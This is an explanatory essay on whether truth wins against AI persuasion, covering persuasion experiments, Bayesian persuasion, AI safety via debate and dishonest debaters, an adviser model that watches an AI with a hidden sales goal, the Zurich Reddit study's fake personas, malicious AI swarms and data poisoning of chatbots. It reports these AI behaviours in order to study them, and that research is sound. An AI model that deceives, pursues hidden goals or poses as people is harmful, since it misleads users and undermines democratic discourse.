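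In the experiments that compared AI systems with expert human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to how much of what the partner claimed was inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, so inaccuracy accounted for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in suspicion. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people's sense of having learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with persuasion. These are only correlations, because the researchers did not assign accuracy at random, but they help to explain Costello's results. If the number of claims is what persuades people, and listeners can't tell which claims are accurate, then lying doesn't put a persuader at a disadvantage.

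The psychologist Hugo Mercier has a more hopeful view of listeners. In *How Gullible Are We?* (2017), he reasoned that people who believed whatever they heard would have done badly in evolution, so humans ought to have defences against being misled. The experimental evidence he reviewed suggests that they do, and that people compare a message with what they already believe, trust speakers according to how competent and well-meaning they seem, and examine the arguments. He thinks people more often go wrong by rejecting sound messages than by accepting false ones.

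Experience with elections gives this view some support. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay on generative AI in the 2024 elections, concludes that the large effects many people had predicted did not occur, partly because persuading a mass public is hard. 80,000 Hours interviewed Mercier and summarized his position as being that misinformation is barely a problem today. But the models of 2024 were less capable than today's, and election results are a crude way to detect false beliefs.

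Two of Mercier's defences did poorly in Costello's experiments. Participants examined the arguments and rated the misleading AI more highly, and their trust in AI rose most after it had misled them. Comparing a message with existing beliefs may work better, but only for people who know something about the subject.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found limited evidence overall that true claims have an advantage. Students answered puzzles in physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with a correct answer, and GPT-4.5 then argued with them about some of the puzzles. On the questions students felt least sure of, the AI persuaded them 82% of the time when its answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that could be chance. The first question each student discussed was one they had answered very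 confidently. On those questions, the AI persuaded students 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong, in pooled results from two experiments. So students who were confidently right were harder to persuade than students who were confidently wrong, presumably because they had good reasons for their confidence. The researchers had not planned this second comparison.

Knowing the correct answer did not protect students much either. In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues had the AI argue against the correct answer each student was most confident in (95% on average), and 42% of students abandoned it. When students saw only a one-line message giving the wrong answer, 17% switched, so most of the effect came from the conversation.

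Costello's participants were unsure by design, so those experiments provide little evidence about people with firm opinions. The students' answers suggest that people who are confidently right resist falsehood better than people who are unsure, though far from completely. That probably gives true claims some advantage on subjects that the public understands well. But the advantage seems smallest on unsettled questions and among people who have not made up their minds, where debate matters most.

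### Steering a rational listener

Even if education produced better listeners, that would help only up to a point, because a speaker who controls the evidence can steer even a perfectly rational listener without lying. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge only wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both start out believing that 30% of such defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, and must by law report the full result. The judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation.

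The prosecutor's best choice is a test that flags every guilty defendant and also flags innocent ones with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, it flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge can work out what a flag is worth from Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(guilty | flagged) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

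That is just enough to convict, so she convicts 60 people while knowing that only 30 of the 100 are guilty.

| Investigation | Convicted | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| One that reveals everything | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's best | 60 | 30 | 70 |

As the last column shows, the judge gets no more verdicts right than if she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence, even though she has learned something true about every defendant and reasoned perfectly, so all the benefit of the investigation goes to the prosecutor.

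The same arithmetic also limits the speaker. A rational listener's beliefs can't rise on average just because the speaker would like them to. The judge's estimates of guilt average 30% after the test (60 defendants at 50% and 40 at zero), as they did before it. So no prosecutor, however intelligent, could get this judge to convict more than 60 in 100, because flagging any more innocent people would push the probability that a flagged defendant is guilty below one half. A judge who required 90% certainty would convict at most about 33, only three of them mistakenly. High standards of proof therefore protect a listener even against a far cleverer speaker, as long as the speaker reports results honestly and the listener understands how he chose them.

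Real listeners rarely have either protection. In Costello's first experiment, people moved 12 to 14 points towards whichever side the AI had been randomly assigned. A judge who understood the set-up would not have done so. Someone chatting with an AI usually can't see which facts it considered and left out. An AI that palters misleads with true statements, selecting facts as a prosecutor does, but the listener doesn't know that any selection took place.

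### What a rival changes

If the defence can also order tests and the prosecutor sticks to his plan, the defence can copy his trick with a test that clears every innocent defendant and 29 of the 30 guilty ones. This test clears 59 of the 60 people whom the prosecutor's test flagged, and 30 of those 59 are innocent. That is slightly more than half, so the judge acquits all 59 and convicts one person. If the prosecutor had revealed everything, he would have won 30 convictions.

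Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, proved a general version of this. Either side can always reveal the whole truth, so neither will accept a result worse for it than full disclosure. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, neither can do better than full disclosure for long. Ravindran and Cui showed that at least one speaker can exploit anything that stays hidden, so with almost any directly opposed interests the listener learns the truth, even if no speaker cares about it.

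Some evidence also suggests that people behave this way. In Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion*, volunteers played the speakers and listeners in a laboratory. A speaker with no rival used a noisy test, as the theory predicts, and the listener went along with it. Two competing speakers revealed more information in total.

The result depends on each side being able to investigate for itself. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, likewise found that competition tends to bring out more information when every speaker can freely choose tests. Ravindran and Cui showed that competition can leave the listener knowing less when speakers can choose from only a few tests. For instance, two advocates who depend on one company's data might not expose what that company has chosen not to collect. The proofs also assume that the listener hears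 both speakers and interprets everything correctly, and that speakers can't fake their results, but when Gemini argued for conspiracy theories, 89% of its claims were false.

Courts try to meet these conditions through law. They have rules about evidence, punish perjury, and require the judge or jury to hear both sides. Goldman and Cox compared the market for ideas with this adversarial system, while acknowledging that richer clients can still hire better lawyers. They noted that the open market has no equivalent of a jury. A person who talks to one chatbot every evening may hear only one side of a question, because nothing requires them to hear the other.

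### What decides whether truth wins

In these experiments, whether people ended up better or worse informed depended much more on the speaker than on the listener. Similar people discussing similar theories moved towards the truth with GPT-5.2 and away from it with Grok, although both models had the same instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if audiences can't screen out inaccurate claims, accuracy will depend on the people who build and deploy AI systems. Those people can evidently give truth an advantage when they want to. Costello's accuracy instruction took a single change to the prompt and did not make the debunking AI measurably less effective. The law might one day require developers and deployers to give truth that advantage.

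Having an AI decline to argue for what it considers false, however, works only as well as the AI can tell what is true. That was fairly easy with a set of theories of which fact-checking rated only 2% as true. But participants also brought up whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which many experts dismissed at first and later treated as an open question. Such an AI would have withheld the best case for that kind of theory when people most needed to hear it. Mill would have recognised this as an assumption of infallibility, made by a company instead of a government. A rival gives truth a more robust advantage, because nobody has to decide in advance who is right, but this works only for listeners who hear the rival out.

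## Answering AI speech with AI speech

Brandeis's remedy for harmful speech was more speech. Someone who can't out-argue an AI system might still apply this remedy by having a second AI system argue back. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) developed this idea in *AI safety via debate* for a different purpose, which was to help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They proposed that when nobody can tell whether a system's answer is right, an equally capable system should attack it and a person should judge the exchange.

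### How AI debate works

In AI debate, two AI systems of equal ability, usually copies of one model, compete in a zero-sum game. Each answers the same question, then they take turns making short statements, and a less able judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. In the original version, each system chooses its own answer, so neither has to defend one it considers false.

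Irving and colleagues used the example of choosing a holiday, with one system recommending Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. Each system has an incentive to pick the most damaging objection, and they follow a single chain of objections until one has no reply. Similarly, a beginner at Go can't evaluate a champion's move, but can count the score once two champions have finished the game.

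The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". An opponent needs to find only one flaw in a story that the liar has to keep consistent throughout. Irving and colleagues treated this claim as something to test in each setting.

Sometimes the advantage is easy to see. Suppose a council's accounts list 1,024 payments, and an AI system called Alice claims that they total £900,000, which is £100,000 too much. The judge has no time to add them up. Instead, she asks Alice for the totals of the first 512 payments and the last 512, and checks that they add up to £900,000. If they do, at least one of them must be wrong, and Alice's opponent, Bob, says which. Alice splits that half into two lots of 256, Bob again picks a wrong one, and they repeat this until one payment is left, after ten halvings. Alice says that this payment was £103,000, but the judge looks at the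 receipt and finds that it was £3,000. The judge has done ten small sums and read one receipt. If Alice's total had been right, she could have given correct figures at every step, and Bob would have had no error to find. A million payments would need only ten more halvings.

Irving and colleagues described this procedure for counting prime numbers to illustrate a general result. Suppose the judge can only do calculations whose length grows manageably with the size of the question, which computer scientists call polynomial time. If she hears from one AI system, she can settle questions whose answers come with a short proof she can check. This class is called NP and includes sudoku, where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check. If she hears from two perfect debaters, she can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a manageable amount of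 memory, however long it took.

One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on turns. There may be no short proof, because a winning move has to work against every possible reply. In symbols, with H as the judge's final check and q as the question, the claim is

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

or in words, Alice can say something such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further answer, and so on until the judge agrees with her. The judge hears only one of these sequences. That is enough if both sides play perfectly, because Bob will already have chosen the replies most likely to sink Alice's claim.

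Irving and colleagues called this an analogy. It assumes, unrealistically, that the debaters have unlimited computing power and argue perfectly, and that the judge never gets the last step wrong.

### Arguments that nobody can untangle

Bob could expose the false total only because he had added up every part of the accounts himself, so debate saved work for the judge but not for him. In many arguments, the honest side knows that a conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong.

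Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. Their simplest example is a very large number that cryptographers know is not prime. A dishonest debater picks some value X and argues that the number has no prime factor below X and none above it, so it has none at all. The honest debater knows that one of the two statements must be false but can't say which without finding a factor, which is enormously harder than showing that one exists.

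Barnes and Christiano did not expect this particular trick to fool a judge, because the honest proof looks so different. But they found that a dishonest debater could apparently build a similar argument for every physics problem they had been studying with human debaters. Each argument had many plausible steps and a few errors, and neither debater knew where the errors were. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest debater can also say about a long argument that is sound.

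They also observed that experts can be justifiably confident of far more than they can prove to a layperson step by step, because much of their confidence comes from experience. This probably affects ordinary public debate too. A specialist may recognise that a clever argument is wrong well before finding the error, and will sound evasive until then.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, still described the problem as a subject of active research. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras have since made some progress. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), they devised rules under which an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent, as long as the argument is stable. Roughly, this means that small errors in the argument's parts don't overturn its conclusion.

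Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found simpler rules for the same kind of argument. In their example, the judge will accept a claim if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two-thirds of them meet that test. If in fact no more than half do, she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counted. Bob then has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one of her papers at random. Ten random picks would catch her about 94% of the time.

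Now suppose Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim. A single bad paper would reverse the conclusion, so Bob would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, he can win by showing that Alice's argument is this fragile.

That seems a sensible way to treat arguments built on fuzzy human judgments, but sometimes the correct count is 50 out of 99, and then Alice can't use it to defend the truth. Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do fundamentally better unless they draw on knowledge of how people reach their individual judgments. AI debate is therefore well suited to claims with more evidence than they need, and badly suited to long chains of reasoning that fail if any step is wrong.

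### Judges with opinions, and questions without receipts

Even a good refutation fails if the judge won't accept it. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. Two honest debaters might both accept a premise that the judge rejects.

Debaters may also adapt to the judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested four AI models on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. The researchers first established which side each model took, then described a judge who would probably disagree and let the model choose which side to argue. The models tended to choose the judge's side. They won more often when they argued for their own view, which supports the idea that lying is harder, but another AI system rated their arguments for the opposite view as better written. The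 AI judge also favoured whichever debater spoke second in each round.

Judges can also lose patience. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes how a debater can make misleading claims that take so long to refute that the judge gives up and goes with a first impression.

Some disputes can't be narrowed to a fact the judge can check. Irving and colleagues pointed out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the judge never sees the coin. An argument about whether prison sentences should be shorter may come down to how much weight to give punishment against mercy, which the judge can't look up. Debate could still help with the factual parts, such as whether longer sentences reduce crime.

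### Experiments with human judges

The first results were poor. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people one argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer about a text they had not read in full, and the arguments did not help them answer correctly. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments and again found no benefit.

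Longer debates worked better. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited most of their debaters from New York University's debate team. The debaters read a science-fiction story and argued over a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and short, software-verified quotations from the story.

For comparison, the researchers introduced consultancy, in which one expert argues unopposed for one answer. The consultant had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. Judges did better with debates, which were also a third shorter. When GPT-4 argued in place of people, the researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy.

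Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had more success with AI models as the debaters. They made the models more persuasive, mainly by generating many drafts and keeping the one a judge would probably find most convincing. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants, which argue unopposed, led to less accurate ones. If that holds generally, persuasive AI is dangerous mainly when nobody answers it.

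This result may not hold generally. Khan and colleagues noted that without verified quotations, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story. Their debaters were also models from 2023, which were more inclined to honesty than a system built to deceive would be.

Two later experiments used real-world claims about which people already had opinions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims, such as that home-made cloth masks block less than surgical masks, in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The AI debaters and consultants all had relevant sources to cite.

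In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

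| Experiment | Debaters | Correct before or without help | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | About 50% | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | AI | 63.2% (debate), 61.4% (consultancy) | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | AI | 41.3% (debate), 51.3% (consultancy) | 57.6% | 48.8% |

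Debate beat consultancy by about ten points in all four comparisons, which is fairly impressive across such different tasks. But in the last one, people still scored not far above the 50% they would get by tossing a coin. Carro's debate group also happened to start ten points lower than the consultancy group, so some of its improvement may just be people moving back towards chance.

Rahman's results show why consultancy did so badly. Of the people who started with the wrong answer, 75% changed their minds when the consultant argued for the right one, compared with 51% of those who started with the right answer and heard the consultant argue for the wrong one. True claims had some advantage, but the damage from false ones cancelled it out. Among people with mainstream views, 23% of consultancies turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 9% of debates. Sceptics improved by similar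 amounts with both methods.

Most chatbots answer factual questions correctly much more than half the time, so a person who asks an honest chatbot would do better than the consultancy figures suggest. The figures are a better guide to what happens when someone deploys a chatbot to argue for a position regardless of the facts.

Carro and colleagues got their best results by combining judgments. When they grouped participants who had read debates and weighted each person's vote by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Simple majority voting reached 62.5%. Letting participants discuss the debate afterwards didn't improve accuracy further. These results are mildly encouraging for democracy, which also relies on combining votes, but elections don't weight votes by confidence, and voters have rarely all just read the same debate.

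People who are too busy to judge might hand the job to a weaker but trusted AI system, but the same experiments give reason for caution. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When several copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a case, those in the minority tended to give in, and they abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. On panels of different models, those in the minority abandoned wrong answers more readily.

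### When the judge can already see the evidence

In the story experiments, the judge could not read the text, so debate helped partly because the debaters found the relevant passages. The benefit shrinks when the judge can also read the text. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and others in which debate without hidden evidence did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

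Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which debate still helps. They gave AI judges programming and logic problems, each with a proposed solution the judge could read in full. One model defended its own solution, either alone or in a debate with a critic, a second model that could agree or object. Adding the critic clearly helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's points. In the two pairings where it didn't help, judges mostly summarised those points. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the finding makes sense.

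Surprisingly, a single independent criticism provided nearly all the benefit, and rebuttals added little. If the same is true of people, a listener may not need to hear a whole debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) goes further and has the two AI systems work together to reduce their disagreement to a few simple points that a weak judge can verify.

### An adviser in the conversation

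An adviser model requires less of the listener than a debate does. It follows the user's conversation with another AI system and privately warns the user of manipulation, but it can't block or change what the other system says. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) calls such a model a warden and reports a test of one with 120 participants.

Each participant made four decisions after talking to an AI system: which candidate to hire, what access to give a coding assistant, which strategy to present to a board, and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund that paid the broker a high fee. It achieved that goal 65.4% of the time when participants had no adviser and 30.4% when they had one. The adviser helped most with investments, where it cut the AI's success rate by 45 percentage points. In hiring, the reduction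 was 19 points, which could be due to chance.

The adviser also made people warier of honest help. When the AI had no hidden goal, participants with an adviser were 8.6 points less likely to make the choice that suited the task. In the hiring conversations, the adviser too often mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. Some of this wariness was harmless, as when some participants refused a coding assistant access to a whole folder but offered to upload the files it needed.

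Whether an adviser is worth using depends on how common manipulation is. Advisers prevent 35 manipulated decisions in every 100 dishonest conversations but spoil about nine decisions in every 100 honest ones. If both kinds of bad decision are equally harmful, advisers do more good than harm only when more than a fifth of all conversations are manipulative. For most people today, the share is surely lower. If being manipulated is ten times as harmful as being overcautious, the threshold falls to about one conversation in 40. Advisers may therefore make sense for large purchases or access to private files well before they make sense for everyday chat.

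The adviser in this study was a weaker model than the one it was watching. Wachowiak and colleagues varied the adviser's capability in 9,408 simulated conversations, with AI systems standing in for the users. The manipulator succeeded 34.7% of the time with no adviser, 13.5% with one no more capable than the simulated user, and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. Most of the protection therefore didn't require an adviser as capable as the manipulator, which is more encouraging than one would expect from the theory of debate. However, simulated users were a poor guide to individual people, and the harm to honest help was greater, at 14.8 points.

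Nobody knows yet how much of the effect on people came from the advice and how much from the reminder that someone was watching. Participants rated their trust in the adviser at 3.9 out of 5, and nothing checked the adviser. Wachowiak and colleagues raise the risk that an adviser could be more suspicious of some political or religious views than others. Such an adviser could steer its users while appearing to protect them. None of the four decisions was political, and it is harder to say where a campaigner's enthusiasm becomes manipulation than to say that a broker is hiding a fee.

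### What public argument lacks

AI opposition helped people in several of these experiments, but the researchers had to arrange it. Outside the laboratory, a person usually asks one AI system a question and decides whether to believe the answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this has the structure of consultancy, and that the person may also make mistakes when checking what the system says.

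The debaters in Carro's and Khan's experiments were also closely matched. They were copies of one model with the same word limit, so neither could win by producing more text, as AI did against the expert human persuaders in Hackenburg's experiments. Public argument has no word limit, and one side may be able to afford better AI than the other.

Small rules also made a large difference. In an early test by Irving and colleagues, two AI players took turns revealing six pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple image classifier, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest player won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its digit at the start, but only 74.4% if the liar could change its answer during the game. Barnes and Christiano had similar trouble with human debaters who made vague statements and later chose the most convenient meaning. Their solution for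 AI, which can't be used with people, was to save a copy of the debater at the moment it spoke, so that its opponent could later question the copy about what it had meant.

Finally, the judges were attentive, mostly because they were paid. Rahman's participants spent about 11 minutes on each claim. Even among Michael's judges, who knew that the researchers would rank them on accuracy, a third of the mistakes came after they ended the debate too soon. Voters, unlike jurors, can stop listening whenever they like, and a free society can't reasonably make them continue.

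## When voices and votes can be copied

People judge a view partly by the arguments for it and partly by how many others seem to hold it. A politician who receives 5,000 letters about a hospital closure can tell that many people care about it before opening any of them, because somebody took the trouble to write each one. Elections make this count exact by giving every citizen one vote. In Mill's day a pamphleteer could print thousands of copies, but readers could see that they were copies. An AI system can write 5,000 letters that all sound different and sign each with a different name.

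### The arithmetic of flooding

Suppose that 10,000 people use a forum and each posts once a day. Someone then adds 1,000 AI agents, programs that can act without step-by-step instructions, and each agent posts 50 times a day. The people's share of the posts falls to

10,000 / (10,000 + 1,000 × 50) = 1/6

When AI agents write five of every six posts, a reader with time for 30 posts a day hears from about five people instead of 30. To hear from 30 again, she would have to read 180 posts. She hears from fewer people even if everything the agents write is polite and accurate.

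Agents can also mislead her about what other people believe, which is a separate harm. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 people want a new bypass and 6,000 don't.

| Agents added (50 posts a day each) | Posts written by people | Posts in favour of the bypass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 40% |
| 1,000, divided as the people are | 17% | 40% |
| 1,000, divided equally | 17% | 48% |
| 100, all in favour | 67% | 60% |
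| 1,000, all in favour | 17% | 90% |

If the agents mirror public opinion, they crowd people out without misrepresenting them. A hundred agents on one side make a minority look like a majority, even though people still write two-thirds of the posts. Flooding the forum equally from both sides also distorts the picture, because it makes a clear majority look like an even split.

Copying also removes the main reason for trusting a crowd's judgment. If 1,001 people each have a 55% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. If 1,001 copies of one AI system have the same chance but always give the same answer, their majority will be right 55% of the time. A reader who mistakes the copies for separate people will trust their majority far too much.

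These sums wrongly assume that every post is equally likely to be read. Platforms rank posts, and most get little attention. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter in 2016, about 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and researchers could detect no effect on opinions or turnout. AI text on the web also seems to be concentrated on pages that few people visit. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that nearly a quarter of web pages contained some AI text by August 2026, up from almost none before 2022, but that the most central pages in the web's network of links were the least likely to contain it.

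But ranking can deprive ordinary people of an audience. If platforms and readers cope with a flood by relying on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame, only celebrities and large organisations will keep their audience. Holmes's "unknown man" would still be free to publish his leaflet, but hardly anyone would see it.

### The Reddit experiment

The best-documented case of AI systems posing as ordinary people in a political argument is the University of Zurich's covert experiment on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, which ran from November 2024 to March 2025. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary, describes how they randomly assigned each post to one of three methods. In the first, the AI models saw only the post. In the second, they also received another model's guess at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's history.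 The third used a model trained on comments that had changed people's minds. For every post, the system drafted 16 replies, a model picked the best through a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked it. One of the experiment's accounts then posted it, usually after about 15 minutes.

Members of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. Comments written with the three methods earned deltas 17%, 18% and 9% of the time respectively, compared with 3% for human commenters. Profiling the author made almost no difference, which fits what Hackenburg and colleagues found about tailored arguments.

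The persuasion figures deserve some caution. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because the others had since been deleted. The Decoder reported totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of under 8%. This rate is not directly comparable with the researchers' figures, but it suggests that they may overstate the AI's persuasiveness. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* also objects that the study had no controls for trolls or other bots on the forum. The 3% figure for humans includes every hasty comment, whereas each AI comment had been chosen over 15 alternatives.

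According to the researchers, no user raised the possibility that AI had written the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the 1,532 comments, from 33 accounts, that Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release. The AI claimed an identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a history of trauma, in 43% of them and appealed to personal experience in 65%. One comment defended ordinary people's right to take part in democracy by citing construction workers the AI claimed to have met.

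A fake persona does more damage than an ordinary false claim. When one account posed as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, readers could check its arguments, but they were also given false evidence that a Black man held this view. People rely on such evidence when they infer what a group believes from what its members say online.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes the objections to the experiment. The researchers experimented on people without their consent, broke the forum's rule against AI comments, and used an account that posed as a rape victim. They replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The university at first defended the project, calling the risks minimal, though it gave the lead researcher a formal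 warning. It later told 404 Media that the results would not be published.

The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum, without deceiving anyone. That method would not have shown whether members notice AI accounts among them, so the researchers were right that some questions need deception. But that doesn't mean they had to deceive these members, or that they couldn't have asked the moderators first.

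Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell University, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if its members no longer trusted that they were talking to people. Exposing fake voices can also lead people to doubt real ones. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studied another Reddit forum, where members guess whether pictures and other media are authentic, and found that the odds of members mistaking a real item for AI rose by about 16% a month. Someone who posts a genuine photograph of a police beating may increasingly have to prove that the beating happened.

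### What has happened and what is forecast

The Zurich accounts were few, and a person checked everything they wrote. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper for the journal *Science*, warns of much larger operations. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards a shared goal while varying what they say, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human supervision, and can work across several platforms. Such a swarm could join many unrelated communities and make one opinion look popular in all of them. It could also test thousands of messages an hour, or drive a journalist out of public life with abuse that seemed to come from thousands of people.

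Most of this is still a forecast. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), Schroeder and others report no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying strategy and local knowledge while AI supplies volume and translation.

Simpler operations already exist. One state-backed campaign published more articles after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that attract few human visitors, apparently so that AI developers will collect the text and train chatbots on it. If this works, people who never visit those sites could get a false impression of what many sources believe from a chatbot they trust.

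Answering such campaigns with more speech, as Brandeis would have, can make flooding worse because a counter-swarm also takes up attention. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues add that honest campaigners can't use invented people, and that platforms tend to reward outrage more than careful replies. They would allow defensive AI agents only with clear labels, independent oversight and evidence of an actual manipulation campaign.

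Nobody has a good count of AI-written political speech. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) is the broadest recent measurement, covering websites, emails and social media posts from the campaigns of 12,977 American candidates between 2023 and 2025. Detection software classified 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images as wholly or partly AI-generated. The researchers found only one notice disclosing AI use on all the websites, and none in 505 posts with images that the software had flagged.

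The 6.1% figure for images is weak evidence because the detector's false alarms could account for all of it. When the researchers tested the detector on 340 pictures, half of them made by AI, it wrongly flagged about one in ten of the genuine pictures, or 5.2% of the whole set. The text detector has been more accurate, but it can miss AI writing that a person has edited. About half of the 129 candidates who had reported paying for AI tools showed no detectable AI content, although many of those tools were for jobs like phoning voters.

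Campaign material has a candidate's name on it, so readers know whose voice it is even when AI writes it. Fake accounts would break the link between voices and people, but they are harder to measure because their operators try to avoid detection. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts and comments from 2024–25 looked no more machine-written than those from 2021–22. This is only mildly reassuring, because the study covered forums where people ask for help and its main detector was unreliable on comments.

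### Votes for sale

Public consultations are partly speech and partly voting, because officials often count the responses. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including about 7.7 million that one college student submitted without needing a language model. Today someone could use a language model to write a different argument for each comment, so officials could no longer spot fakes by looking for repeated text.

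No country lets AI systems vote. Goldstein and Salib consider what would happen if one did, perhaps because people came to think that AI systems had interests of their own. AI systems are much cheaper to copy than people are to raise, and their makers have more control over their preferences than parents have over how their children vote. If each system had a vote, whoever bought the most computing power could make the most voters. If each AI voter cost £5 to run, a single buyer could match an electorate of 50 million people for £250 million.

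Goldstein and Salib think markets can handle copying far more easily than elections can, since a trader with an algorithm already makes millions of transactions a day. Unlike an election, a market is supposed to give more weight to people who spend more.

Their first remedy is to deny the vote to AI systems that merely do what a particular person wants, because that person would in effect vote twice. This works for an obedient assistant, but it is harder to apply to a system whose maker trained it to share his politics and then set it free. That system would be voting on its own preferences, even though they were copied from its maker's.

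A second option is to cap the AI share of the vote. A cap stops AI systems from outvoting people, but it doesn't stop one owner from using copies to control the whole AI share. If AI votes made up 10% of the total and all went to one candidate, she could win a two-way race with just under 45% of the human vote. A cap would therefore also need some limit on copying.

Goldstein and Salib suggest limiting how fast AI systems may reproduce, or requiring new ones to vary randomly in ideology or to have basic liberal values built in. To enforce a limit, officials would have to decide what counts as one AI system when the same program can run in a million places at once. Random variation would make it harder to create a bloc of loyal voters, but somebody would have to choose the range of ideologies. Building in liberal values seems to conflict most with liberal principles, because it lets the state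 decide in advance what some of its voters believe.

They would put many of these rules in constitutions, so that ordinary majorities could not change them. They argue that all sides should accept such rules if gaming the vote is expensive, its outcome is uncertain, and it could destroy what everyone gains from democracy. A company that expected to own most of the world's computing power might be fairly sure it would win, and so have less reason to accept the rules. That is a reason to settle them before AI systems can vote, while nobody yet has a bloc of AI voters to defend.

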